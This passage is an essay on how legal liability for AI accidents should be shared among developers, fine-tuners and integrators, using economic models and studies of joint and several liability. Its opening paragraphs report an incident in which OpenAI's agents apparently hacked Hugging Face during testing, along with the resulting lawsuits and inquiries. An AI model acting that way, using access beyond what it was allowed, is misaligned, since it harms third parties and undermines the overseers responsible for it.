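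Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the words "misaligned" and "rogue". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They point out that OpenAI resumed the tests after a security alert. In SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the critic Hutchins similarly blames reduced guardrails, poor isolation and weak monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

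The critics are right that a company should not escape liability by calling its agents rogue. But "misaligned" can also describe a flaw in training, which a developer controls. If a product has four makers and the integrator says the model went rogue, it is blaming the developer or the fine-tuner, and it should have to support that claim with a rerun. OpenAI could not shift the blame this way, because it had developed the models, set the safeguards and run the tests itself.

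*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a California law that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that it acted on its own. They can still argue that someone else was at fault. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relied on the law when it sued OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

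California's attorney general sued OpenAI separately on 16 November. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had been singled out and had worked to address "misaligned model activity". The non-profit seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to its suit. Neither case is likely to produce a ruling on how several firms should divide a loss.

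Both cases may still produce evidence. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues observe that nearly everything the public knows comes from a report by OpenAI, another by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, a blog post by Hugging Face and a conference talk by OpenAI staff. METR's report did not cover how well the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation had worked. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and including none of its employees' reasoning.

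A Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission are investigating, and a coalition of states has demanded more openness, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general had also served a subpoena before suing. A subpoena can force a company to hand over the internal messages in which staff discussed whether to stop the tests, while a company writing its own report can leave those messages out.

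## Working out how the shares change spending on safety

A firm has more reason to prevent an accident when it would bear a larger share of the liability. A smaller version of the triage case, with only a base-model developer and an integrator, shows this. An accident would cost the patients 100 million. The developer can train the model to ask about missing symptoms, and the integrator can run a proper trial of its rule for calling in a nurse. Each precaution costs 5 million.

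If neither firm acts, the chance of an accident is 20 per cent. Either precaution alone lowers it to 12 per cent, and both together lower it to 5 per cent. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of 20, 12 or 5 million. Adding the cost of the precautions brings the total to 20 million if neither firm acts, 17 million if one does and 15 million if both do, so both firms should act.

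### Fixed shares under strict liability

Suppose both firms are strictly liable and each bears half of any loss. The table shows each firm's expected total cost, in millions.

| | Integrator acts | Integrator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts | 7.5 each | Developer 11, integrator 6 |
| Developer does nothing | Developer 6, integrator 11 | 10 each |

The developer saves money by doing nothing, whatever the integrator does. It pays 6 million instead of 7.5 million if the integrator acts, and 10 million instead of 11 million if the integrator doesn't. The integrator faces the same choice, so neither acts. Each pays 10 million, although each would pay only 7.5 million if both acted.

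An 80/20 split does slightly better. The firm with the larger share saves at least 5.6 million by spending 5 million, so it spends the money. The other would save at most 1.6 million, so it spends nothing, and the total cost is 17 million. Channelling all liability to one firm has the same result. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in the 1980s that a party with no exposure to a loss spends too little on preventing it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this point to the layers of an AI system and to the people who supervise them.

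No other fixed split solves the problem. Once one firm has taken its precaution, the other firm's precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 7 percentage points. If that second firm bears a share *s* of the loss, spending 5 million saves it an expected 7*s* million, so it acts only if *s* is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The two firms cannot both meet this threshold, because their shares add up to 100 per cent.

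Letting the patients collect the whole sum from either firm doesn't change the firms' incentives here. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, show that when liability is strict, solvent firms have the same incentives under joint and several liability as under several liability, and that these incentives are too weak. In their example, two firms dump waste at one landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. A firm that dumps more pays a larger share, but the other firm still pays for part of the extra damage.

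### The team problem

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies the same problem among people who work together and share what they produce, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof. Suppose the members divide the team's output exactly among themselves, and nobody can observe how hard each one works, only the total output. Each member will work hard enough only if they lose a full pound whenever their own slacking costs the team a pound. Since nobody knows who slacked, every member must lose a pound. With *n* members, these penalties add up to *n* pounds when the team has lost only one. Shares that add up to the total output therefore cannot make everyone work hard enough.

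The solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the whole. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise, and no member keeps what is left over. In the two-firm case, this would mean charging each firm at least 71.4 million after an accident. Both would then act, but together they would owe about 143 million for a loss of 100 million. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a similar proposal by Miceli and Segerson, in which each polluter pays for the additional damage its own waste causes.

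Compensation law normally rules this out, because an injured party may not collect more than its loss. A legislator could send the extra 43 million to the treasury as a fine. It should not go to the injured party, which would then profit from the accident.

Economists have found some exceptions that keep the total at 100 per cent. In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) considers a contract for team members who dislike risk, which punishes all but one of them when the result is bad. With two firms, one would pay everything, and neither would know in advance which. A firm that looks only at averages treats an even chance of paying 100 million like a certain bill for 50 million. A more cautious firm considers the even chance worse and may take the precaution to avoid it. Few legislators would want to assign liability at random, but joint and several liability without a right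 of contribution comes close to doing so, since the patients choose which firm pays.

Better measurement is a more practical exception. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that when a team has several separately measured results, an exact division can almost always produce efficient choices if the number of results exceeds the total number of choices the members make divided by one less than the number of members. Four firms with one choice each need more than 4/3 results, so two are enough. Two such firms would need three. In the triage case, a contract that measured only how many patients wait too long would have one result, which is too few to meet this condition. It could also track how often the model sounds certain about incomplete descriptions.

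### Paying according to fault

A court can avoid the team problem by examining what each firm did. Under a fault rule, a firm that took its precaution owes nothing, which leads both firms to take theirs. If only the integrator skips its precaution, it owes the whole loss, so it saves 5 million but can expect to pay 12 million. If both skip, they share an expected loss of 20 million. However they divide it, at least one of them can expect to pay 10 million or more and would have done better to spend 5 million on its precaution.

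If the court requires the efficient level of care, both parties take it under any rule for sharing the loss, including one that gives no right of contribution. This result is usually credited to *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980). *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) proves a version of it. Landes and Posner used the result to defend the old rule against contribution, which critics had called inefficient.

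Even when both firms are careful, an accident happens 5 per cent of the time, and under a pure fault rule the patients then receive nothing.

A legislator can keep the patients' protection by making the firms strictly liable to them and dividing the cost between the firms by fault. The firms pay half each if both are careful, but if only one is careless, it pays everything. With a careful partner, the integrator then expects to pay 7.5 million if it acts and 12 million if it doesn't. With a careless partner, the figures are 5 million and 10 million. Each firm therefore acts whatever the other does, and the payments never exceed 100 million. The space treaty uses this combination for collisions that harm people on the ground in a third state. The combination works where fixed shares fail because the court has evidence about each firm's conduct, which Holmstrom's team lacks.

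The evidence need not be very good. Suppose the court can identify a lone careless firm in a proportion *r* of accidents and otherwise divides the loss equally. A careless integrator with a careful partner then expects to pay 12 × (0.5 + 0.5*r*) million, which exceeds the 7.5 million cost of being careful once *r* is above 25 per cent. This assumes that the court never blames a careful firm. A court that often did would need to identify more of the careless ones.

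Golding examines courts that measure care imperfectly. If the parties know no more than the court, the court can usually offset its errors by adjusting the level of care it requires, whatever the sharing rule. If the parties know more, rules that allow contribution can work better than rules that don't. AI firms usually know far more about their own testing than a judge does, which is a good reason to keep the right of contribution.

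Several liability can weaken a fault rule. Kornhauser and Revesz point out that a careless firm may escape part of the loss because the law assigns that part to a careful firm, from which the injured party cannot collect. Suppose a statute fixed equal shares and only the integrator was careless. It would owe 50 million and expect to pay 6 million, which is still just enough to make it take the precaution. If its share were below 42 per cent, it would save money by skipping the precaution. The problem disappears if shares follow fault, because a careful firm's share is then zero. It also does not arise when each firm causes a separate injury, as Kornhauser notes in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (2013).

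### Claims that are hard to prove

So far, the injured party has always been able to prove its case. Kornhauser and Revesz also consider a claim for $100 against two equally blameworthy firms, with a 50 per cent chance of success against each. Under several liability, the claim is worth $50 on average. Under joint and several liability, its value depends on whether the outcomes against the two firms are linked. If they are independent, the claimant defeats at least one firm three times out of four and collects the full $100, so the claim is worth $75 on average. If the claimant will always either defeat both firms or lose to both, the claim is worth $50.

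In the triage case, the chances would be closer to independent if the patients had to prove a separate defect in each layer, but closely linked if the outcome depended on one disputed fact, such as whether faster treatment would have helped.

The higher value strengthens the firms' incentives, which is not always an improvement. Joint liability brings the expected payment closer to the harm if the firms were at fault and the patients merely struggle to prove it, but it makes the firms pay too much if there is real doubt about their fault.

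Joint liability also places a heavier burden, relative to fault, on the firm with the smaller share. Suppose one firm bears 25 per cent of the fault and the other 75 per cent, with independent chances as before. The first can expect to pay $31.25 and the second $43.75, so the first has a third of the second's fault but expects to pay almost three quarters as much. This may lead it to take some useful precautions, but a developer with a small role could also refuse to supply hospitals.

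### When one firm has little to lose

Suppose the integrator has assets of only 10 million. It cannot lose more than that, so its precaution saves it at most 0.8 million under strict liability and 2 million under a fault rule. Under either rule, it has no financial reason to spend 5 million on the precaution.

If liability is strict and several, with equal shares, the developer owes 50 million after an accident. Its own precaution would save it 4 million, so it doesn't take the precaution either. If an accident happens, the patients bear the 40 million that the integrator cannot pay.

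Joint and several liability changes both decisions, because the developer has to cover the other 90 million. Its own precaution costs 5 million and now saves it 7.2 million, so it takes the precaution. It can then gain by paying another 5 million for the integrator's precaution, which lowers the chance of an accident from 12 to 5 per cent and saves the developer 6.3 million.

Who bears the uncollectible share therefore affects safety as well as compensation. When the patients bear it, the two firms together pay only 60 million of a 100 million loss. The two precautions together would cost 10 million and lower the firms' expected payments by 9 million, so the firms would not take them even if they cooperated perfectly.

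A pure fault rule gives the developer no such reason to help. Once it has taken its own precaution, it owes nothing, and patients bear the losses from the integrator's carelessness. To make a wealthy firm pay for a poorer partner's precautions, the law has to hold the wealthy firm liable even when it was careful itself.

Research on ordinary products supports the same conclusion. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, report the findings of Hay and Spier (2005) on products whose users injure other people. If the users can pay in full and everyone can see what the manufacturer spent on safety, holding the users liable is enough. If the users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable.

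However, joint liability can discourage care when the remaining firm has limited assets. Suppose one of two polluters is bankrupt and the other has 40 million. Handling its waste carefully would cost the second firm 15 million. Under several liability, it would owe 20 million if it was careful and 60 million if it wasn't. It would lose 35 million in total by taking care and all 40 million by not doing so, so it takes care. Joint liability adds 30 million for the bankrupt firm's waste, so the second firm would owe 50 million even if it was careful. It would lose everything either way, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on care.

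Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. In their model, joint liability leads to better choices than several liability when the solvent firm is wealthy, several liability leads to better choices over a middle range of wealth, and the two rules do equally badly when both firms are poor. A mid-sized integrator covering a bankrupt fine-tuner's share could fall into that middle range. The argument for joint liability is therefore strongest when at least one participant can pay the whole loss.

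### What it takes to watch a partner

The developer's offer to fund the integrator's precaution works only if the developer can see whether the integrator uses the money properly. This is difficult in AI because, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, users best understand how they will use a system. A developer could pay for a trial of the nurse rule and still not know whether the trial covered the right patients.

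The developer also needs a contract that lets it require the trial and cut off access if the integrator refuses. A firm that sells access through its own servers can write such a contract, but one that has published its model's weights may not even know the integrator exists.

Finally, the developer must have few enough partners, or large enough ones, to make supervising them worthwhile. In the example, it gains 1.3 million by funding the second precaution, but the gain disappears if supervising the integrator costs more than that. For a small product with a possible loss of 100,000 and precautions that cost 5,000 each, the gain would be only 1,300, which would barely cover a lawyer's fee for reading the contract. A developer with thousands of such customers is more likely to raise its prices, turn away risky uses or build one safeguard for everybody. States that launch a rocket together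 can supervise each other more easily, because they are few and can carry out inspections before the launch.

If insurance were compulsory, insurers could do the supervising. They would have to charge less to firms that take precautions, since an integrator that pays a flat premium saves nothing by being careful.

### A provider and its competing customers

The two-firm example leaves out prices and competition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing downstream firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm separately over an access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add for its own product, and finally the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. In the basic version, only the downstream firms face penalties or lose reputation when accidents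 happen.

The provider bears none of that cost, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. It may invest too little, though, because it has only enough bargaining power to capture part of the gain. Together, the customers would be willing to pay for more safety, but each bargains only for itself.

The provider's level of safety data can fall far below the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Let *φ* be the provider's bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *ρ* measure how well its safety data carries over to its customers' tasks. If the customers pay flat subscriptions and add some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider reaches a fraction of that level equal to *φ* to the power 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, that fraction is only a quarter.

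The downstream firms tend to err in the other direction, by spending too much on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm values a reduction in its accident costs about 2.3 times as highly as the industry does. If their products were unrelated, each firm would value the reduction only as highly as the industry does.

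Industry profit leaves out what consumers gain from lower prices and greater output. Once those gains count, the firms in the same five-firm example invest too little. This broader measure still does not directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that it can raise or lower the best level of investment, because a safer product sells more and greater use can bring more accidents. Tougher competition can also reduce overall safety by shrinking the profits that a precaution protects.

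### When the provider passes its liability on

Tsoy shows that making the provider liable does not always correct its underinvestment. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the customers to the provider, the provider charges higher fees, and investment and profits stay the same. For example, an integrator that no longer has to pay 2 million a year in expected accident costs would pay the developer 2 million more for access.

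The result depends on total liability staying the same and on customers paying according to use. It also depends on the provider and each customer bargaining over the customer's safety investment together with the fee. In the basic version, each customer chooses that investment on its own. Finally, the model assumes that nobody goes bankrupt, so the firm that the law names can always pay.

Under these conditions, the provider and its customer choose the safety measures that suit them jointly and use the fee to divide the cost. The same would happen in the two-firm example if the developer and the integrator could sign an enforceable contract about both precautions. They would save 5 million between them by acting, even with fixed shares of 50 per cent each. Fixed shares cause trouble in that example because the firms have no such contract.

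New liability, such as making firms liable for harm that the injured previously bore themselves, has two opposing effects on safety spending. It makes accidents more expensive for the firms, which encourages them to invest in safety. But it also lowers their profits, so they produce less and have less to gain from being safe. The first effect is larger if investment can prevent most of the newly covered harm. Shifting existing liability from one solvent firm to another, by contrast, may change only the price of access. A legislator whose aim is safety should therefore first look for losses that no firm currently pays for.

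### Safety standards that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models minimum safety standards instead of liability. In the model, a developer makes a general-purpose technology and a specialist adapts it. The regulator announces the minimum standards, and the two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the technology, and the specialist can make it safer. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, while each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

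The table shows the results of their formulas when the firms split the revenue equally and all the cost and revenue factors equal 1.

| Minimum standard | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

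A minimum of 0.4 for the specialist reduces the safety of the product, which would have reached 0.5 without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 without any help or leave the market, so the developer stops investing and still keeps its half of the revenue. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has that effect. A minimum above 0.5 cannot make the product less safe than it would be without regulation.

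Standards for both firms work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Without regulation, the developer could not trust the specialist to keep a promise to invest more, because the specialist would gain by breaking it once the developer had done its part. The standards make the promise credible, which may explain why some firms ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, seemingly because the two papers make different assumptions about how downstream firms respond to a less safe base model. Tsoy assumes that they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone until they reach their own target, so a low minimum changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues assume that the downstream specialist adds the same amount of safety however safe the technology already is, unless a minimum forces it to add more. Tsoy's assumption is reasonable for flaws that a customer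 can find and train away. Laufer and colleagues' assumption fits better when the customer cannot see the flaw or has to accept the base model as it is.

A fault rule that applied only to deployers might backfire in the same way, because it would also set a minimum standard of care that developers could rely on. If courts required only modest checks from clinics, a developer could count on those checks and do less itself. The developer's own liability would limit this, unless contracts shifted that liability back to the clinic.

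### A person who checks the output

Neither of these models includes a nurse who can overrule the assistant. De Chiara and colleagues model a professional who receives an AI recommendation about whether to do something risky and can pay to check it before deciding. The AI's developer privately chooses how much to invest in its accuracy. A wrong decision by the professional harms other people and damages the professional's reputation.

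If the professional is liable, they check the system's recommendation whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because customers cannot see the improvement and will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional may follow the recommendation without checking it.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with a risky action that is worth 4 to the professional. In 30 per cent of cases, the action would do 20 of harm to others and 4 to the professional's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 per cent of the recommendations that the AI based on false information. "Accuracy" is the chance that the AI used sound information; otherwise its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. Their formulas give the results below. The combined gain is what the two parties earn after all costs and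 compensation.

| Accuracy before investment | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the professional check? | Chance of harm | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Professional | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Professional | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

Holding the professional liable is better with the weaker system, because the professional's check prevents far more harm than the developer's investment does. A check on the stronger system finds less and sometimes makes the professional give up an action that would have been safe. Developer liability then produces the larger combined gain, so the best rule can change as AI improves. But harm is more common under developer liability with both systems. A legislator who gives extra weight to avoiding injuries could reasonably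 keep the professional liable even after developer liability starts to produce the larger combined gain.

In the model, holding the professional liable only if they failed to check leads to too much checking, some of it done only to escape liability. A fixed split has the same weakness as in the two-firm example, because a larger share for the professional improves checking but weakens the developer's reason to invest.

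All this depends on the developer's investment being hidden. If customers could observe accuracy, they would pay more for a better system, and holding the professional liable would be enough. In Tsoy's model, customers know what the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, so the provider invests even without liability. Reliable published test results could therefore have some of the effect that legislators expect from changing the shares. Where customers cannot verify a developer's claims, the developer needs to be liable too.

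### Losses larger than the firms

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as firms add safety data, and it assumes that AI does not let one firm drive its rivals out of the market. Its finding that liability is passed on through fees without harm should not be applied to a disaster that would bankrupt everyone involved.

Suppose the accident in the two-firm example could cost 10 billion, while the developer and the integrator together own 100 million. Lowering the chance of an accident from 12 to 5 per cent would reduce the potential victims' expected losses by 700 million, but under strict liability it would reduce the firms' expected payments by at most 7 million. If the second precaution cost 50 million, the firms would not take it under any division of liability, even with a fault rule. A legislator would have to require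 the precaution directly or make someone with far more money liable for the loss.

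## Checking the predictions against observed behaviour

The calculations so far assume that firms weigh the cost of a precaution against the payments it is likely to save them. Researchers could test this assumption when most American states limited joint and several liability, largely between 1985 and 1992. A typical reform set a fault threshold for joint liability, commonly 50 per cent.

Such a reform could make firms more careful or less careful. Suppose a wealthy building contractor hires a small scaffolding firm. Under joint liability, an injured passer-by can collect everything from the contractor, and the scaffolder may never have to pay. After the reform, the scaffolder is more likely to have to pay for its own mistakes, so it should take more care. But the contractor no longer has to cover the scaffolder's share if the scaffolder has no money, so it has less reason to inspect the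 scaffolding.

### Accidental deaths

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, compared accidental death rates before and after the reforms. They used death certificates from every state between 1981 and 2004, for a total of 1,224 yearly observations. They excluded car accidents, because many other state laws affect them, and drug overdoses, because they seldom lead to lawsuits. Most of the remaining deaths were from falls, drowning, suffocation and fire.

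Death rates fell by 2.8 per cent after a state limited joint liability, or by 3.4 per cent once the researchers allowed for other changes to injury law. Allowing for error, the 2.8 per cent estimate could be as low as about 1 per cent or as high as 4.5 per cent. If every state had such a law, a 2.8 per cent fall would mean about 1,400 fewer deaths a year. Death rates fell by about 2 per cent for reforms up to two years old and by 4.6 per cent for those more than five years old. The fall was clear only among children up to the age of five and people aged 65 or over, which suggests that landlords and other owners of premises became more careful, while employers did not.

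This result favours the first account, in which each party takes more care because it is more likely to have to pay its own share. Carvell and colleagues add that a wealthy defendant now gains by bringing other wrongdoers into court. Even a scaffolder with no money would lose time giving evidence, which might make it more careful too.

The researchers also checked other explanations. Deaths outside hospitals fell at least as much as other deaths, so better treatment of the injured is unlikely to be the cause. As they had predicted, they found no effect on car deaths or overdoses, but the overdose estimate is too imprecise to be much of a check, since it is compatible with a change of more than 15 per cent in either direction.

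The main doubt comes from an earlier study, in which Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found that limits on joint liability had no significant effect on accidental deaths that didn't involve cars. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to overdoses, which they treat separately, and to their own allowance for each state's long-term trend. Both choices are sensible, but a result that depends on them is less secure than one that holds with or without them. Neither study directly measured how much care people took.

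### Doctors and births

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined the same kind of reform using records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. During that period, 25 states changed at least one of the four injury laws in the study. Where states limited joint liability, doctors performed fewer caesarean sections and induced labour less often, and mothers had fewer complications. Caps on compensation for pain and suffering had the opposite effects.

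Both findings fit the idea that doctors respond to their own liability. Doctors earned roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, and they performed some caesareans that the patient did not clearly need. Under joint liability, the hospital often paid for the resulting injuries. Doctors who expect to be personally liable have a reason to avoid unnecessary operations, but a cap on damages weakens that reason.

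That exposure is only partly financial. Doctors' insurance premiums did not depend on their individual records, and claims rarely exceeded their cover. But a federal register lists every payment made on a doctor's behalf, and hospitals can search it. Lawsuits also take time and cause distress.

Most of the laws in Currie and MacLeod's study covered injuries of every kind, and courts in Illinois and Ohio struck down whole packages of reforms on constitutional grounds unrelated to childbirth. This makes it less likely that trends in medicine caused the legal changes, which is the obvious threat to the study. The results also held when Currie and MacLeod repeated their analysis without each large state in turn.

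Later work on hospital patients is consistent with this. According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, Iizuka examined discharge records from 1994 to 2007 and found fewer preventable complications after joint liability reforms. A 1996 study of elderly heart patients by Kessler and McClellan is harder to use because accounts of its findings conflict. Currie and MacLeod report that it found no significant effect of reform on patients' health, but Carvell and colleagues, including Currie and MacLeod, report that it found limits on joint liability reduced deaths.

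### Two experiments on care

Researchers can observe care directly in a laboratory. For *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (2021), Garcia, Jacob and Lambert recruited 240 students in Strasbourg and paired each with a richer or poorer partner. In each of 20 rounds, both partners secretly chose how much to invest in reducing a harm that was certain to happen. Each then owed half of the harm, regardless of how much they had invested. Under the joint rule, the richer partner also covered whatever the poorer one could not pay.

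The table gives the averages. The net benefit is what the pair owned and earned, minus the harm.

| Assets of the two partners | Rule | Richer partner invested | Poorer partner invested | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 55 (both can pay) | Joint | 13.1 | 9.0 | 62 | 248 |
| 120 and 55 (both can pay) | Several | 12.6 | 7.8 | 78 | 236 |
| 120 and 20 (one can pay) | Joint | 15.9 | 3.1 | 104 | 162 |
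| 120 and 20 (one can pay) | Several | 15.5 | 0.9 | 108 | 171 |
| 80 and 20 (neither can pay) | Joint | 2.1 | 0.6 | 423 | −149 |
| 80 and 20 (neither can pay) | Several | 3.4 | 1.4 | 394 | −123 |

Lack of money reduced care under both rules, as the theory predicts, but the differences between the rules did not match its predictions. When both partners could pay, the harm was about a fifth lower under joint liability, although the theory predicted no difference. When only the richer partner could pay, that partner invested about the same under either rule, although the theory predicted a much larger investment under joint liability (19.6) than under several liability (16.1). Several liability produced the larger net benefit because poorer partners spent more under joint liability without reducing the harm by much.

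Garcia and colleagues conclude that several liability suits industries in which firms are likely to be insolvent, but their measure of net benefit does not account for who bears the harm. When only one partner can pay, the average harm is 104 under joint liability, and victims would collect all of it. Under several liability, the average harm is 108, and victims would collect only 74. A legislator who also wants to compensate victims could reasonably choose joint liability despite its slightly smaller net benefit.

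Inexperience may also explain some of the difference. Under joint liability, poorer partners with assets of 20 invested 7.2 in the first round and 1.6 in the last. More importantly, no student could inspect a partner's precautions, pay for them or choose a different partner, so the experiment could not test the second account, in which a solvent firm supervises a weak one.

Another experiment compared fixed shares with shares that depend on conduct. Jacob, Lambert and colleagues, in *Information disclosure under liability*, put people in groups of four that faced a possible loss of 200 tokens. Each member could invest up to 19 tokens a round to make the loss less likely. The loss was certain if nobody invested, and its probability fell to about 6.5 per cent if everyone invested the maximum.

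Some groups divided any loss equally. In others, each member paid in proportion to how far their investment fell short of 19 tokens. For example, if two members invested 19 tokens, one invested 14 and one invested 4, the last two fell short by 5 and 15, so they paid 50 and 150 tokens.

People invested more when their shares depended on their conduct, as the two-firm example in the previous section suggests. The researchers also told some groups that everyone would see the photographs and first names of the five people who invested least. This increased investment only in groups with equal shares, which then did about as well as groups with conduct-based shares and no naming. If a contract fixes AI firms' shares in advance, publishing each firm's safety tests might therefore make up for some of the lost incentive. However, the experimental conditions favoured conduct-based shares, because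 the computer measured everyone's investment perfectly and everyone could pay.

### Settlements and sales under Superfund

Superfund, the clean-up law described earlier, generally imposes joint and several liability. In theory, this rule can encourage or discourage settlement, depending on how closely the defendants' chances at trial are linked. In *Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability*, Chang and Sigman extended that theory from two defendants to any number and tested it on Superfund lawsuits. They found that the rule did not discourage settlement and may have encouraged it.

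Their evidence is indirect because the same federal rule applied throughout, so they had no similar cases under several liability for comparison. They instead checked whether settlements varied with the circumstances of each case as their model predicted. Dopuch, Ingberman and King (1997) made the missing comparison in the laboratory in *An experimental investigation of multi-defendant bargaining*, studying negotiations under both joint and proportionate liability. But bargaining starts after the harm has happened, so we can't tell from either kind of study whether anyone took more care beforehand.

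Joint liability also affects whom firms deal with. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases* (2014), Chang and Sigman found that joint liability substantially increased the amount the government recovered, and they warned that this could deter people from buying contaminated land to redevelop it. Their earlier theoretical paper, *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields*, explained that this could happen because a sale can add a defendant, which gives the government more chances to win.

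In the earlier example of a $100 claim with even chances, a second defendant raises the expected payment from $50 to $75 if the outcomes are independent. If selling the land adds that defendant, the seller and buyer together expect to pay $25 more, so they may decide against the sale even if the buyer would make better use of the land.

Chang and Sigman point out that the same distortion can affect any decision that changes how many firms are liable for a harm. An AI developer might do the fine-tuning itself to avoid adding a defendant, even if a specialist would do it more safely.

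### Spills and small firms

Joint liability may also change which firms do dangerous work. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed the production of Kepone, a pesticide, to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. Dust covered the plant's floor and irritated the skin and eyes of people working nearby. The authorities fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32.

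Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, recount this case and look for evidence that the practice was widespread. They studied injuries from chemical spills in American states from 1987 to 1995, using about 360 yearly observations. Over that period, the number of states that held polluters strictly liable for clean-up costs rose from 27 to 40, while the others required proof of fault.

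Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability roughly halved the number of injuries once they modelled states' choice to adopt it, though this estimate did not allow for changes over time that affected every state. Before they modelled that choice, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states, and still about 40 per cent more after allowing for each state's permanent characteristics, probably because states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. A separate calculation, limited to states with strict liability, found a slower decline in injuries of about 10 per cent over five years.

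The result changes from double to half, so it depends heavily on the model. The researchers predicted which states would adopt strict liability partly from past injuries. Past injuries probably also predict later ones directly, which could bias the estimate. Their software could not calculate the usual correction for having predicted adoption first, so the result may be less certain than it appears. Thirty-four of the states with strict liability also had joint and several liability, which makes the effects of the two rules hard to separate.

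In states with strict liability, having 10 per cent more manufacturers with up to 20 employees was associated with about 12 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger manufacturers made no clear difference. In states with a fault rule, injuries rose with the number of larger manufacturers instead. One would expect this pattern if large firms had passed their riskiest work to small ones that could not pay for an accident.

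However, the data give the number of firms in each state and do not record which firm caused a spill or who had hired it. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but that their number did not necessarily grow. By contrast, Ringleb and Wiggins, in a 1990 study that Alberini and Austin cite, found that many small firms entered the most hazardous industries after strict liability for workers' long-term illnesses took effect.

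Under several liability, Allied Chemical would have owed only its own share, so it could easily have avoided paying for much of the damage by handing the work to a company worth $32. Joint liability removes that advantage as long as the law counts the firm that handed over the work as a participant.

### What carries over to AI

The studies of accidents and childbirth offer the best evidence that limiting joint liability can increase care, but the effect depends on the weaker party having something to lose. The triage fine-tuner has much less to lose than an insured doctor with a reputation to protect. It pays the same 4 million under either rule, so the reform would give it no new financial reason to be careful. The other three firms would pay less and so have less reason to supervise it.

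The medical evidence would apply better if the fine-tuner had to carry insurance for its full 20 million share and the insurer charged more for careless work. A public register of payments, like the one for doctors, could also give small AI firms a reputation to protect. In that case, limiting joint liability might improve safety without leaving patients uncompensated.

Carvell and colleagues found no effect on car accident deaths, where compulsory insurance and penalties for drunk driving already influence behaviour. The rule for sharing liability may likewise matter little for AI products that a regulator tests before release. It would matter more for a general chatbot or an internal software agent that nobody outside the firm has approved.

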